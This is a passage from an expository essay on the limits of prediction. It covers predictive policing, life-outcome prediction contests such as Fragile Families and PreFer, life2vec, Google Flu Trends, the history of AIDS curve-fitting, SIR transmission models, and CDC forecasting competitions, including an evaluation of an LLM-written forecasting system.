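| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| 10% and 20% | 67% | 100% | 73% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports from residents reduce the feedback without removing it, but in these examples they reduce it a lot. The danger of runaway feedback is therefore much smaller for burglary than for drug offences, and Lum and Isaac's simulation is poor evidence about the product that PredPol sold in Los Angeles.

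Lum answered these objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare police records with an independent measure from health surveys. Her more important point was that residents' reports are uneven too, because people in some neighbourhoods call the police more readily than in others. Correcting for patrols cannot fix this. If only half the burglary victims in one district call the police and all of them do in another, the forecast will be wrong even if no officer acts on it.

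Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler also compared arrests on the two kinds of day in the Los Angeles trial. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Arrests were about twice as frequent inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, but crime was also roughly twice as frequent there. This is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. The researchers admit that the comparison can't show whether arrests were biased in both cases. They also counted only arrests, so they would have missed any increase in stops and searches.

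### Forecasts for places and forecasts for people

*Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* records that the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, after years of local opposition, and that Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that year and Oakland in 2021. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers in 2023 and moved its customers to its own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code for predicting crimes.

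In *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias in US cities* (2022), Victor Rotaru and colleagues forecast crimes in Chicago a week ahead, in areas about 1,000 feet across. Their AUC was around 0.9, which news reports misreported as 90 percent accuracy. As with the aftershock network, the AUC measures how well the model ranks places, not how many of its alarms are false. A map of permanently dangerous streets can also have a high AUC. Rotaru's group also used the model to study policing. Their analysis suggested that when crime rose, enforcement shifted from poorer neighbourhoods to wealthier ones.

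The British government has meanwhile returned to forecasting where crimes will occur. In August 2025 it announced plans for an AI-assisted map of England and Wales, due by 2030, to help forecast crimes such as stabbings. The map is to combine data from the police, local councils and social services, so it will depend on how each of them keeps its records.

European Union law restricts forecasts about people more than forecasts about places. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on a profile or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban does not cover maps of where burglaries are likely.

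## Predicting how individual lives turn out

Police forecasts are hard to judge because patrols can change both the crimes and the records. In 2017 a group of sociologists ran a prediction contest that avoided this problem, because the data came from a long-running research survey and nobody acted on the predictions. The organisers withheld some of the answers until the end. Even the best entries did little better than a regression with four variables.

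### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used these data for a contest that 160 teams entered, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

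The teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had faced eviction, how much material hardship it suffered, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. For half of the families, the teams also received the outcomes to fit their models. The organisers used part of the other half for a public ranking during the contest and kept the rest for the final score.

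They scored the predictions by R² on the held-out families:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions ÷ sum of squared errors of the average).

This is the skill formula from the village example, with squared errors and with the average of the training families as the baseline. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. Suppose the average grade in the training data is 3.0, and two models make predictions for four new children:

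| | Actual grade | Average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Child 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Child 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Child 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| R² | | 0 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Model B predicts nearly the same grade for everyone, and it would have been among the winners. The best R² in the contest was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error is only 10 percent smaller than it would be from predicting the average every time.

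The four-variable regression used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9. It was only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams used very different methods, but even the two most different entries had predictions closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the actual outcomes.

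A model that scores low on predicting a rare event can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that only 6 percent of the training families had faced eviction, and warns against comparing R² between outcomes of different frequency. Suppose a model gives a tenth of the families a 24 percent risk of eviction and the rest a 4 percent risk, and both figures are correct. Its R² is only 0.06. A charity that can help one family in ten would reach 40 percent of the families facing eviction if it used this model, and 10 percent if it chose families at random.

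The contest was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the teams could fit their models to grades and evictions from the same survey round they had to predict, but for different families. If a recession had made evictions more common by the time the children turned 15, the training data would have included its effect. Rehak's objection that social patterns may not last therefore can't explain the low scores. The relation between childhood data and outcomes at age 15 was the same in both halves of the data, but it was weak.

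### Forty families and two kinds of error

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or much worse than the winning model predicted. They also divided the expected squared error into two parts:

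E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Here Y is the outcome, X is all the survey answers, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part is irreducible error (the paper's term), the variation in outcomes among people who gave exactly the same answers. The second part is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for those people.

Suppose only three children gave a certain set of survey answers, their grades are 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 2.5 for each. The average squared error is 0.92. Of this, 0.25 is learning error, which a better model could remove by predicting 3. The other 0.67 is irreducible, because no model can distinguish the three children by their answers. But a new survey question might distinguish them, so this error is irreducible only for a given set of data.

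The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Some events happened too late for the survey. One girl, called Bella in the paper, lost her father after the last interview the teams could use. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who went to an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered once his mother ordered him back upstairs.

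The survey also missed circumstances that already existed when it was taken. Lola's grade was higher than predicted (3.75 instead of 3.04), perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. Hennessey's grade was lower than predicted (1.25 instead of 2.71). In the survey, she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, but the interview revealed physical fights and calls to the police.

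These stories are plausible, but the researchers collected them after the grades were known, and some children whose fathers die keep up their grades. The main interviewer did not know the child's grade or the prediction, which reduces the risk of confirmation bias. But 40 interviews cannot show how much of the total error came from each source.

Adding more families to a study reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking each family more questions reduces the irreducible error, but it can increase the learning error because there are more possible relations to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a linear model with only 1,000 variables, plus an interaction between every pair of them, has 500,500 coefficients to estimate. The teams had the grades of at most 2,121 children to estimate them from. An expert who knew which few variables mattered could solve this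 problem, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has such knowledge about how lives turn out.

### Which outcomes are predictable?

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the organisers had happened to choose six unusually difficult outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, fitting up to 15,160 models for each. They selected the best model using one set of families and scored it on another. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

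They also compared each selected model with a regression on one variable, which a program picked automatically. The median improvement in R² was 0.01. These are some of the most predictable outcomes:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² with one variable | R² of selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.58 | 0.59 |
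| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Most of these things change slowly, and a past diagnosis can't be undone, so a simple projection from the earlier value is a reasonable prediction for them. For height, the complex model did far better than a simple model that used only the child's sex. But when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height at age 9, compared with other children of that age, the simple model also scored 0.62. Anyone who knows that tall children usually become tall teenagers could have chosen those two variables.

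The study used standard methods and trained its models on about 1,700 families at a time, so larger data sets and newer kinds of neural network might still give better predictions.

### Whole populations and language models

The best-known attempt with larger data is life2vec, which Germans Savcisens and colleagues introduced in December 2023. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained on Danish government registers. Events in a person's life, such as a new job or a diagnosis, take the place of words in a text. Newspapers reported that life2vec could predict with 78 percent accuracy whether someone aged 35 to 65 would die within four years.

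That figure came from a test group in which half the people had died, so a coin toss would have scored 50 percent. Far fewer die in the general population. Suppose 2 percent do, and the model is right about 78 percent of those who die and 78 percent of those who live. Of 10,000 people, it predicts death for 156 of the 200 who will die and for 2,156 who will survive, so 93 percent of its predictions of death are wrong. Predicting that everyone survives would be right for 98 percent of the 10,000. The people predicted to die do have more than three times the average risk, but this is useful to an insurer only if it adds to what the insurer already knows, such as that people of 64 die more often than people of 36. In its developers' own comparison, life2vec beat life tables and simpler networks, but by a much smaller margin than one would expect from the headline figure.

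A Dutch contest called PreFer gave the same kind of model stronger competition. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report on 147 researchers who tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, from data up to 2020. They could use a detailed survey, and some of them also worked with official registers of the whole population. The score was F1, which combines recall (the share of actual parents that the model identified) with precision (the share of its predicted parents who really had a child):

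F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The best register model had a recall of 64 percent and a precision of 55 percent, which gives 0.59.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes for training | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| F1 if one predicts a child for everybody | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| F1 of a demographic baseline | 0.25 | 0.19 |
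| F1 of stated intentions alone | 0.64 | – |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The best models scored three times as high as the demographic baseline, which used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. But that baseline is weak, since predicting a child for everybody scores higher. The baseline predicted a birth only when the probability was above one half, which is rare, whereas the contestants could choose the threshold that gave the best F1. A single survey question about people's intentions to have children was a much better baseline. It scored 0.64, and only 38 percent of the survey models beat it.

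The registers covered thousands of times as many people as the survey, but models trained on them did not predict better. Part of the survey model's lead in F1 came from births being more common in the survey group, and correcting for this narrowed the scores to 0.63 for the survey and 0.59 for the registers. When both models made predictions for the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error. A version of life2vec and a language model fitted to written-out life histories each scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below an ordinary method based on decision trees. More people would hardly have helped, since the best register model improved very little beyond 100,000 training cases.

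Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score any prediction could reach. In their simulation, couples who wanted a child tried every month, and chance decided when they conceived and whether the pregnancy lasted. Some other couples had a child through contraceptive failure. A model given everyone's age, partnership status and intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated version of the survey, depending on how many births came from contraceptive failure. This ceiling comes from chance in reproduction, not from chaos, as in the weather. The true ceiling may be lower, because the simulated people never change their minds or separate. It may also be higher, because medical data might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance. The best score on real data was 0.76, so better data could probably remove some of the error.

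Recent work with language models reports larger gains, but on different tasks. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the lives of about 65,000 people in a German survey. It was three times as good as the best baseline at predicting an event together with its timing. A threefold improvement could be a rise from 20 to 60 percent or from 2 to 6 percent, and only the first would make individual lives predictable. The model also put shuffled life events back in order, with about 96 percent of pairs the right way round. This is impressive, but it is not a forecast, and general knowledge of the usual order of events, such as school before a pension, helps a great deal with the task.

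*Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by Britons born in 1958. The gain came from the new information in the essays, which can contain details that a questionnaire leaves out, as the story of Hennessey would suggest. But the paper notes that these people's school careers may not resemble those of pupils today. To predict outcomes for today's pupils, a model fitted to the older data would need the relationships it learned to have remained stable, a condition the Fragile Families contest met by design.

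### How much of a message's success is luck?

The same division between missing information and chance applies to success in general. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) treat success as the sum of skill and luck, where skill includes every lasting quality of a person or product. If we knew everyone's skill exactly, the remaining variation in success would be due to luck, and the best possible R² would be one minus luck's share of the total variation. This maximum R² would be close to 1 for a running race and 0 for roulette.

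They tested this on 852 million Twitter messages with links from February 2015, fitting models to the first three weeks and predicting how often users would retweet messages from the final week. Models using only the content had an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the sender, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2, and adding the sender's past success raised it to 0.42. For a smaller set of messages with complete information, it reached 0.48. Past success alone predicted retweets almost as well as all the variables together.

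Other studies had reported much better predictions of what spreads online, but many of them made the task easier by using data on how a message did in the first hours after it was posted. Such data help predict whether a message will keep spreading, but they don't help anyone write a successful one.

Martin and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining variation is luck, because adding variables had stopped helping. This suggests luck but doesn't prove it, since all the models may have lacked the same information. Better evidence comes from their simulation, in which messages spread by chance through an artificial network where they could know everything in advance. Predictions there could be highly accurate, but accuracy dropped sharply if they misestimated a message's appeal slightly, or if some messages were slightly more appealing than others.

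### What social science contributed

Some Fragile Families teams built their models on theory and earlier research, and others started from as many variables as possible. Neither approach clearly won. The team that won for grades, grit and job loss relied mainly on existing data-science methods, according to Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues in *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge*. Sara McLanahan, a sociologist who helped lead the contest, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that she saw two possible explanations for the contest's results: luck matters a great deal in how people's lives turn out, or social scientists' theories leave out something important.

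Social scientists contributed more before the modelling began. They chose the survey questions, and one of them picked the four variables that predicted almost as well as the winning entries. In the Dutch contest, asking people about their plans improved predictions more than adding millions of records did. Keyfitz had found such questions of little use, but he wanted to forecast the number of births over decades, including turning points. People's plans are a good guide to which of them will have a child within three years.

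More than 750 articles had used the Fragile Families data by the time the contest's results appeared in 2020, and those results do not refute them. Most such research concerns averages, and a real difference between averages may be of very little use for predicting one person's outcome. Suppose the children of graduates have an average grade of 3.1, an equal number of other children average 2.9, and grades typically differ from their group's average by 0.7. The gap could matter a great deal to a school system, but predicting each child's grade from the group averages gives an R² of only 0.02.

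Forecasts of totals can likewise succeed when forecasts of individuals fail. Someone who knows only that one woman in five in the village has a baby each year cannot say which women will. If the births are independent of one another, the total for 100 women will typically be within 4 of the expected 20. For a million women, it will typically be within 400 of the expected 200,000, as long as the rate stays at one in five.

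## Epidemics forecast from search queries, fitted curves and transmission models

Infections don't average out the way births in a village do, because each infection can cause several more, while one woman's pregnancy has little effect on her neighbour's. The number of further infections depends partly on the virus and partly on how people behave, so epidemic data fall into both of Rehak's categories, physical and social. Forecasters have tried three methods, sometimes for the same disease: counting internet searches, fitting a curve to past cases, and calculating how an infection passes from person to person.

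### Fifty million search terms

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, a website that estimated how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already collected doctors' reports of flu-like illness, but published them one to two weeks late. Google's engineers thought that sick people's searches would reveal an outbreak sooner. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe a way of choosing the searches that required "no prior knowledge about influenza":

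1. Take the 50 million most common searches and calculate each one's share of all searches, week by week.
2. For each search, fit the line log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × log(Q/(1 − Q)) in each of nine regions. P is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, and Q is the search's share of all searches.
3. Rank the searches by how closely their estimates follow the CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fit.
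4. Add the best searches together, and stop at the number that works best, which was 45.

All 45 searches had to do with flu or related illnesses. But searches about high school basketball were among the next 55, and the fit became much worse when the engineers added the 81st search, "oscar nominations". High school basketball, the Oscars and flu all come in winter.

The engineers then tested the model on 42 later weeks that had played no part in building it, and its correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97. It was hard to imagine a better advertisement for Anderson's claim that enough data could replace theory. (Flu Trends estimated the current week and not a future one, but it depended on stability in the same way as a forecast, because people had to go on searching as they had before.)

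A new strain of flu, H1N1, arrived in the spring of 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the correlation dropped to 0.29 during its first wave. Almost half the search volume in the model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people made fewer of these searches than in an ordinary flu season. The training data contained only seasonal outbreaks, so it did not show this difference. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reported that flu-like illness peaked that spring at 2.7 percent of doctor visits, while Flu Trends estimated 1.5 percent.

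Google rebuilt the model that September with about 160 searches, most of which contained the word "flu". In the winter of 2012–13 the new version overestimated instead, putting the peak at 10.6 percent when it was actually 6.1 percent. Its estimates that season still had a correlation of about 0.95 with the CDC's figures. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that are always double the true figure have a perfect correlation of 1.

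### What went wrong with Flu Trends

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues stressed in a 2014 reply to other researchers, titled *Twitter*, that these problems are not inherent in big data. Earlier that year they had published the best-known criticism of Flu Trends, which had three parts.

The first was that irrelevant searches could match the flu data by chance, because Google had compared 50 million searches with only 1,152 data points. If just one search in 100,000 was irrelevant but happened to match a few flu seasons, 500 such searches would have looked like good predictors.

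The second was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could have increased searches about flu even if flu itself had not increased. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, too long a period for a newspaper scare to explain. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because Google never published the list of searches it used, so outsiders could not check which ones had caused the errors.

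The third part compared Flu Trends with a baseline that used only the CDC's late figures and the time of year. The baseline had an average error of 0.311 percentage points and Flu Trends had one of 0.486, which gave Flu Trends a skill of −0.56. When Lazer's group combined the searches with the CDC's figures and corrected for recent errors, the average error fell to 0.232, a skill of 0.25. The searches were useful, but only when combined with regular measurements of the illness itself.

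Ginsberg and colleagues had never proposed replacing those measurements, and they had warned that a panic or a drug recall could cause false alarms. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of ways to detect outbreaks.

### Farr's rule and the end of AIDS

A much older method needs only the case counts. In 1840 the English statistician William Farr observed that epidemics tend to rise and fall in a symmetrical bell shape. He applied similar reasoning to a cattle plague in 1866. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* explains that cases were still rising, but by a smaller ratio in each four-week period, so Farr predicted that the plague would soon end.

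In a normal curve, the usual bell curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's shrinks by the same factor at every step. Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir fitted such a curve to AIDS cases in the United States from 1982 to 1987. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (March 1990) reported that they projected 21,978 new cases in 1988, 21,604 in 1989, and a fall to 921 by 1995. The factor in their curve was 0.8647. Projected cases in 1989 were 0.983 times those in 1988, so the next ratio was 0.983 × 0.8647 = 0.850, and the one after that was 0.735. The table compares the curve with the cases among adults and adolescents in *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group, through December 1999*.

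| Year | Projected from the bell curve | Diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 21,978 | 35,447 |
| 1989 | 21,604 | 42,674 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 48,634 |
| 1991 | 13,500 | 59,660 |
| 1992 | 8,600 | 78,530 |
| 1993 | 4,700 | 78,834 |
| 1994 | 2,200 | 71,874 |

Late reports and wider definitions of AIDS account for some of the gap. For example, the later series has 28,564 cases for 1987, while Bregman and Langmuir had 19,333. But Bregman and Langmuir expected about 200,000 cases in the whole epidemic, and doctors had reported 230,941 by the end of 1991, before the CDC widened the definition in 1993. The CDC's total was 774,467 by the end of 2000.

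Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, attributes the bell curve's failure to its neglect of how people become infected and ill. AIDS usually appears many years after infection with HIV, and the treatments available in 1990 could not delay it for long, so most people who would fall ill in the next few years were already infected. A survey of blood samples in the late 1980s implied that about five times as many people were infected as the curve predicted would ever develop AIDS. These people could be counted in advance, like the future pensioners in a population forecast, and there were too many of them for the curve to be right.

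The standard method for AIDS, called back-calculation, is built around this delay. If H is the number of people infected in a given year and I(x) is the share of them who develop AIDS x years later, then

cases in year t = sum over x of H(t − x) × I(x).

Suppose 1,000 people caught HIV in 1980 and 2,000 in 1981, and that 5 percent of those infected develop AIDS in the third year after infection and 8 percent in the fourth. These two groups contribute 80 + 100 = 180 cases in 1984. Statisticians use such percentages to estimate past infections from the known AIDS cases, and then to project future cases from those infections.

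Knowing about the delay did not always make projections more accurate. Rothenberg (1993), in *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, compared projections of cumulative US cases to the end of 1991, when the reported total was 230,941. Five carefully chosen curves gave between 185,000 and 324,000, two back-calculations between 84,000 and 295,000, and two simulations of individual behaviour between 240,000 and 256,000. The curves did well on the whole, but it was hard to know beforehand which one to choose. When Rothenberg extended the cases recorded up to 1984 to the end of 1992, a straight line gave 11,068 and an exponential gave 9,311,202, compared with an actual total of 284,840.

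Farr's rule returned in the spring of 2020, when the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle fitted symmetrical curves to deaths from COVID-19, partly because deaths in the Chinese city of Wuhan had risen and fallen roughly symmetrically. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* describes how deaths in Spain and elsewhere stayed near their peak and declined more slowly than the model projected, so the model underestimated the total. There was little reason to expect symmetry, because cases rose while people lived normally and fell while they stayed at home.

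That May, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a chart of daily US Covid-19 deaths with a curve labelled "cubic fit". The curve dropped almost to zero by the middle of the month, when more than 1,000 Americans a day were still dying of the disease. The council described the curve as an aid to visualising the data, which would make it neither a prediction nor a projection. But it extended well beyond the last data point, and readers naturally took that part as a forecast.

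### How an infection spreads through a town

In 1927 W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published a model that starts from the infections themselves. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered or died:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which one infected person would infect others if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. The fraction S/N is there because contact with someone who has already had the disease causes no new infection. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially. Once βS/N falls below γ, recoveries outnumber new infections and the epidemic shrinks.

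Suppose a town of a million people has 1,000 infected, with β = 2 and γ = 1 per week. If we advance the equations one week at a time, each infected person recovers after a week and infects 2 × S/N others in the meantime. The table gives new infections per week. In its last column, people halve their contacts after week 4, so β falls to 1.

| Week | Exponential | Transmission model | Transmission model, contacts halved |
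|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,984 | 3,984 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 15,589 | 15,589 |
| 6 | 64,000 | 56,785 | 14,425 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 156,810 | 12,561 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 168,425 | 10,359 |
| 12 | 4,096,000 | 30,407 | 8,157 |

In week 4 the exponential curve and the transmission model still differ by less than 3 percent. Real case counts are seldom that accurate, so we cannot tell from the early data which model is better. By week 10 the exponential curve predicts more new infections than the town has people, while new infections in the transmission model have passed their peak. We can choose between the two in week 4 only because we know that recovered people are immune, at least for a while.

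The transmission model also explains why Farr's rule often works. Kermack and McKendrick could not easily solve their equations in the 1920s, so they approximated weekly deaths with a symmetrical bell-shaped curve. This approximation is reasonable when symptoms appear quickly and people do not change their behavior. *An IDEA for Short Term Outbreak Projection* found that another simple curve, exponential growth with a damping term, can also work well. After three or four rounds of infection, this curve could project the full course of mild simulated epidemics very accurately, but it greatly overshot those in which each patient initially infected more than five others.

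### When people react

The equations can forecast accurately only if the value of β is accurate. *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* points out that nobody knows the infection rate of a newly emerged virus, so modellers have to infer it from early cases or deaths. Small errors in this estimate compound over time. If someone in the town estimates β as 2.2 instead of 2, the forecast is 10 percent too high after one week of exponential growth and 77 percent too high after six.

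Even a perfect estimate of β may become outdated, because β depends on how often people meet as well as on the biology that determines how easily the virus passes between them. Many people stay at home when hospitals fill up, before any government tells them to, and go out again when the danger seems to be over. This behavior is the part of an epidemic to which Rehak's objection applies. The three equations still correctly track how many people are in each group, but they don't predict β for next month.

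A forecast can itself cause such a change. A forecast is self-altering if its publication or use changes the outcome, or the data later used to check it. Crime forecasts change the data when police use them to decide where to patrol, because police then record offences in those places. Suppose officials in the town publish the transmission model's figures in week 4, and frightened residents halve their contacts. In week 8 there are 12,561 new infections instead of the forecast 156,810, so the forecast was more than twelve times too high. By week 12, about 125,000 people have had the disease, compared with 857,000 if nobody had reacted. Many of the other infections are only postponed, because most of the town is still susceptible. An optimistic forecast can turn out too low if it makes people careless.

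A warning that did not come true was still a good one if the outcome would have been about as bad as forecast had people not reacted, and if they reacted at least partly because of the warning. The low number of infections proves neither, because it would also occur if the forecaster had overestimated β and the public had ignored the warning. A forecaster who takes credit for every disaster that fails to happen could never be shown to be wrong. Better evidence would be a measured fall in contacts soon after the warning, or more infections in similar towns that reacted later. Officials can also publish the last two columns of the table together, each with its assumption about contacts. These columns are projections in the strict sense, and once the actual contacts are known, anyone can check the one whose assumption came closest.

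The CDC's early projections of AIDS cases turned out too high, probably in part because gay men had sharply reduced new infections from the mid-1980s. Rothenberg thought this kind of error mattered little, since the purpose of forecasting an epidemic is to prevent it.

### Forecasting competitions against "no change"

Since 2013 the CDC has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight, and in 2020 researchers set up a similar COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, teams submit forecasts in a common format before anyone knows the outcome. The organisers also combine these into an ensemble, which for COVID-19 cases was the median of all the teams' forecasts (*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*). A baseline model predicts that next week's figure will equal the latest one, with a range based on past weekly changes.

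The contests mostly use the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises a forecast for missing the outcome and for giving an unnecessarily wide range. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) divides each score by that of the baseline, so a figure below 1 means that the forecast beat "no change". These are some of the results for hospital admissions, one to four weeks ahead:

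| Forecast | Type | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FluSight ensemble | combined | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | statistical | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PSI-DICE | transmission | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | transmission | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| SigSci-CREG | statistical | 1.97 | 1.33 |

Six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. Both types included good and bad models. Over a longer period, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that no type was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than transmission models and machine learning when teams forecast doctor visits, but they lost this advantage when the contest switched to hospital admissions. The CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate, either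 because they had learned from experience or because weaker teams had dropped out.

The equations help less here than in the town because the forecasts are short. Over one to four weeks of an ordinary flu season, the number of susceptible people changes slowly, and a statistical model can estimate the current growth rate from recent data. The exponential and the transmission model differ little until later, and by then β may have changed.

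Accuracy also falls quickly as forecasts look further ahead. The FluSight ensemble gave ranges that should have contained the outcome 95 percent of the time. In 2022–23 they contained it 86 percent of the time one week ahead and 78 percent four weeks ahead. The ranges did much worse when flu was spreading fast. In one week of November 2022, only 29 percent of outcomes fell within the ranges issued a week earlier.

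For COVID-19 hospital admissions, *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) gives the ensemble an average score of 14.6, against 24.8 for a naive forecast, a skill of 0.41. But *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the organisers found forecasts unreliable beyond one week for cases and two weeks for admissions, and dropped the longer ones from the main ensemble in September 2021. They kept forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead. People who die of COVID-19 have usually been ill for some weeks, so many of the forecast deaths result from infections that have already happened.

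### Forecasting programs written by AI

Google returned to disease forecasting with a system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, scores it on past data and keeps rewriting the most promising versions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that the resulting program had an average WIS of 26 for COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2024–25, compared with 29 for the official ensemble. Google ran this test after the season was over.

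Bracher and Funk (2026) showed in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that virtually all of the improvement came from an unfair advantage. Hospitals often report late. If a state first recorded 80 admissions for a week and later corrected this to 100, the teams forecasting at the time had to start from 80, while Google's program started from 100. The program and the ensemble were equally accurate when the latest figure was barely revised afterward, but the program's score was 31 percent better than the ensemble's when the revision exceeded a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts, all made when the data were especially misleading, accounted for a fifth of the total difference.

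Other researchers make similar mistakes. *SpatialEpiBench* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) criticises tests that only fit a model to earlier data and check it on later data, because these do not reproduce the conditions of real-time forecasting. The out-of-sample test described at the beginning is therefore not enough for epidemics. The test must also use the figures as they stood on the day of the forecast, including any errors in them.

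Google's system then passed a proper test in the 2025–26 season, when it submitted real-time forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) that an ensemble of the system's programs consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's ensembles. Bracher and Funk add that Google's ensemble topped the rankings for all three diseases. They see no conflict with their criticism, because Google had substantially revised the method and rankings can change a lot between seasons.

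This is a success for machine-made forecasts, but epidemiology contributed to it. In one part of the earlier, retrospective test, 14 programs beat the official ensemble, and ten of them were recombinations of existing methods. In the later system, a second automated check ensured that programs meant to follow a scientific theory did so. The system also handled RSV, for which there was little past data to learn from.

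General-purpose forecasting networks, trained on many kinds of data series, also do well over short periods. *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation* (Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues) tests five of them on diseases including flu, chickenpox and dengue. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du) tries to account for behaviour more directly by giving a language model written information, such as public policies, along with numerical data.

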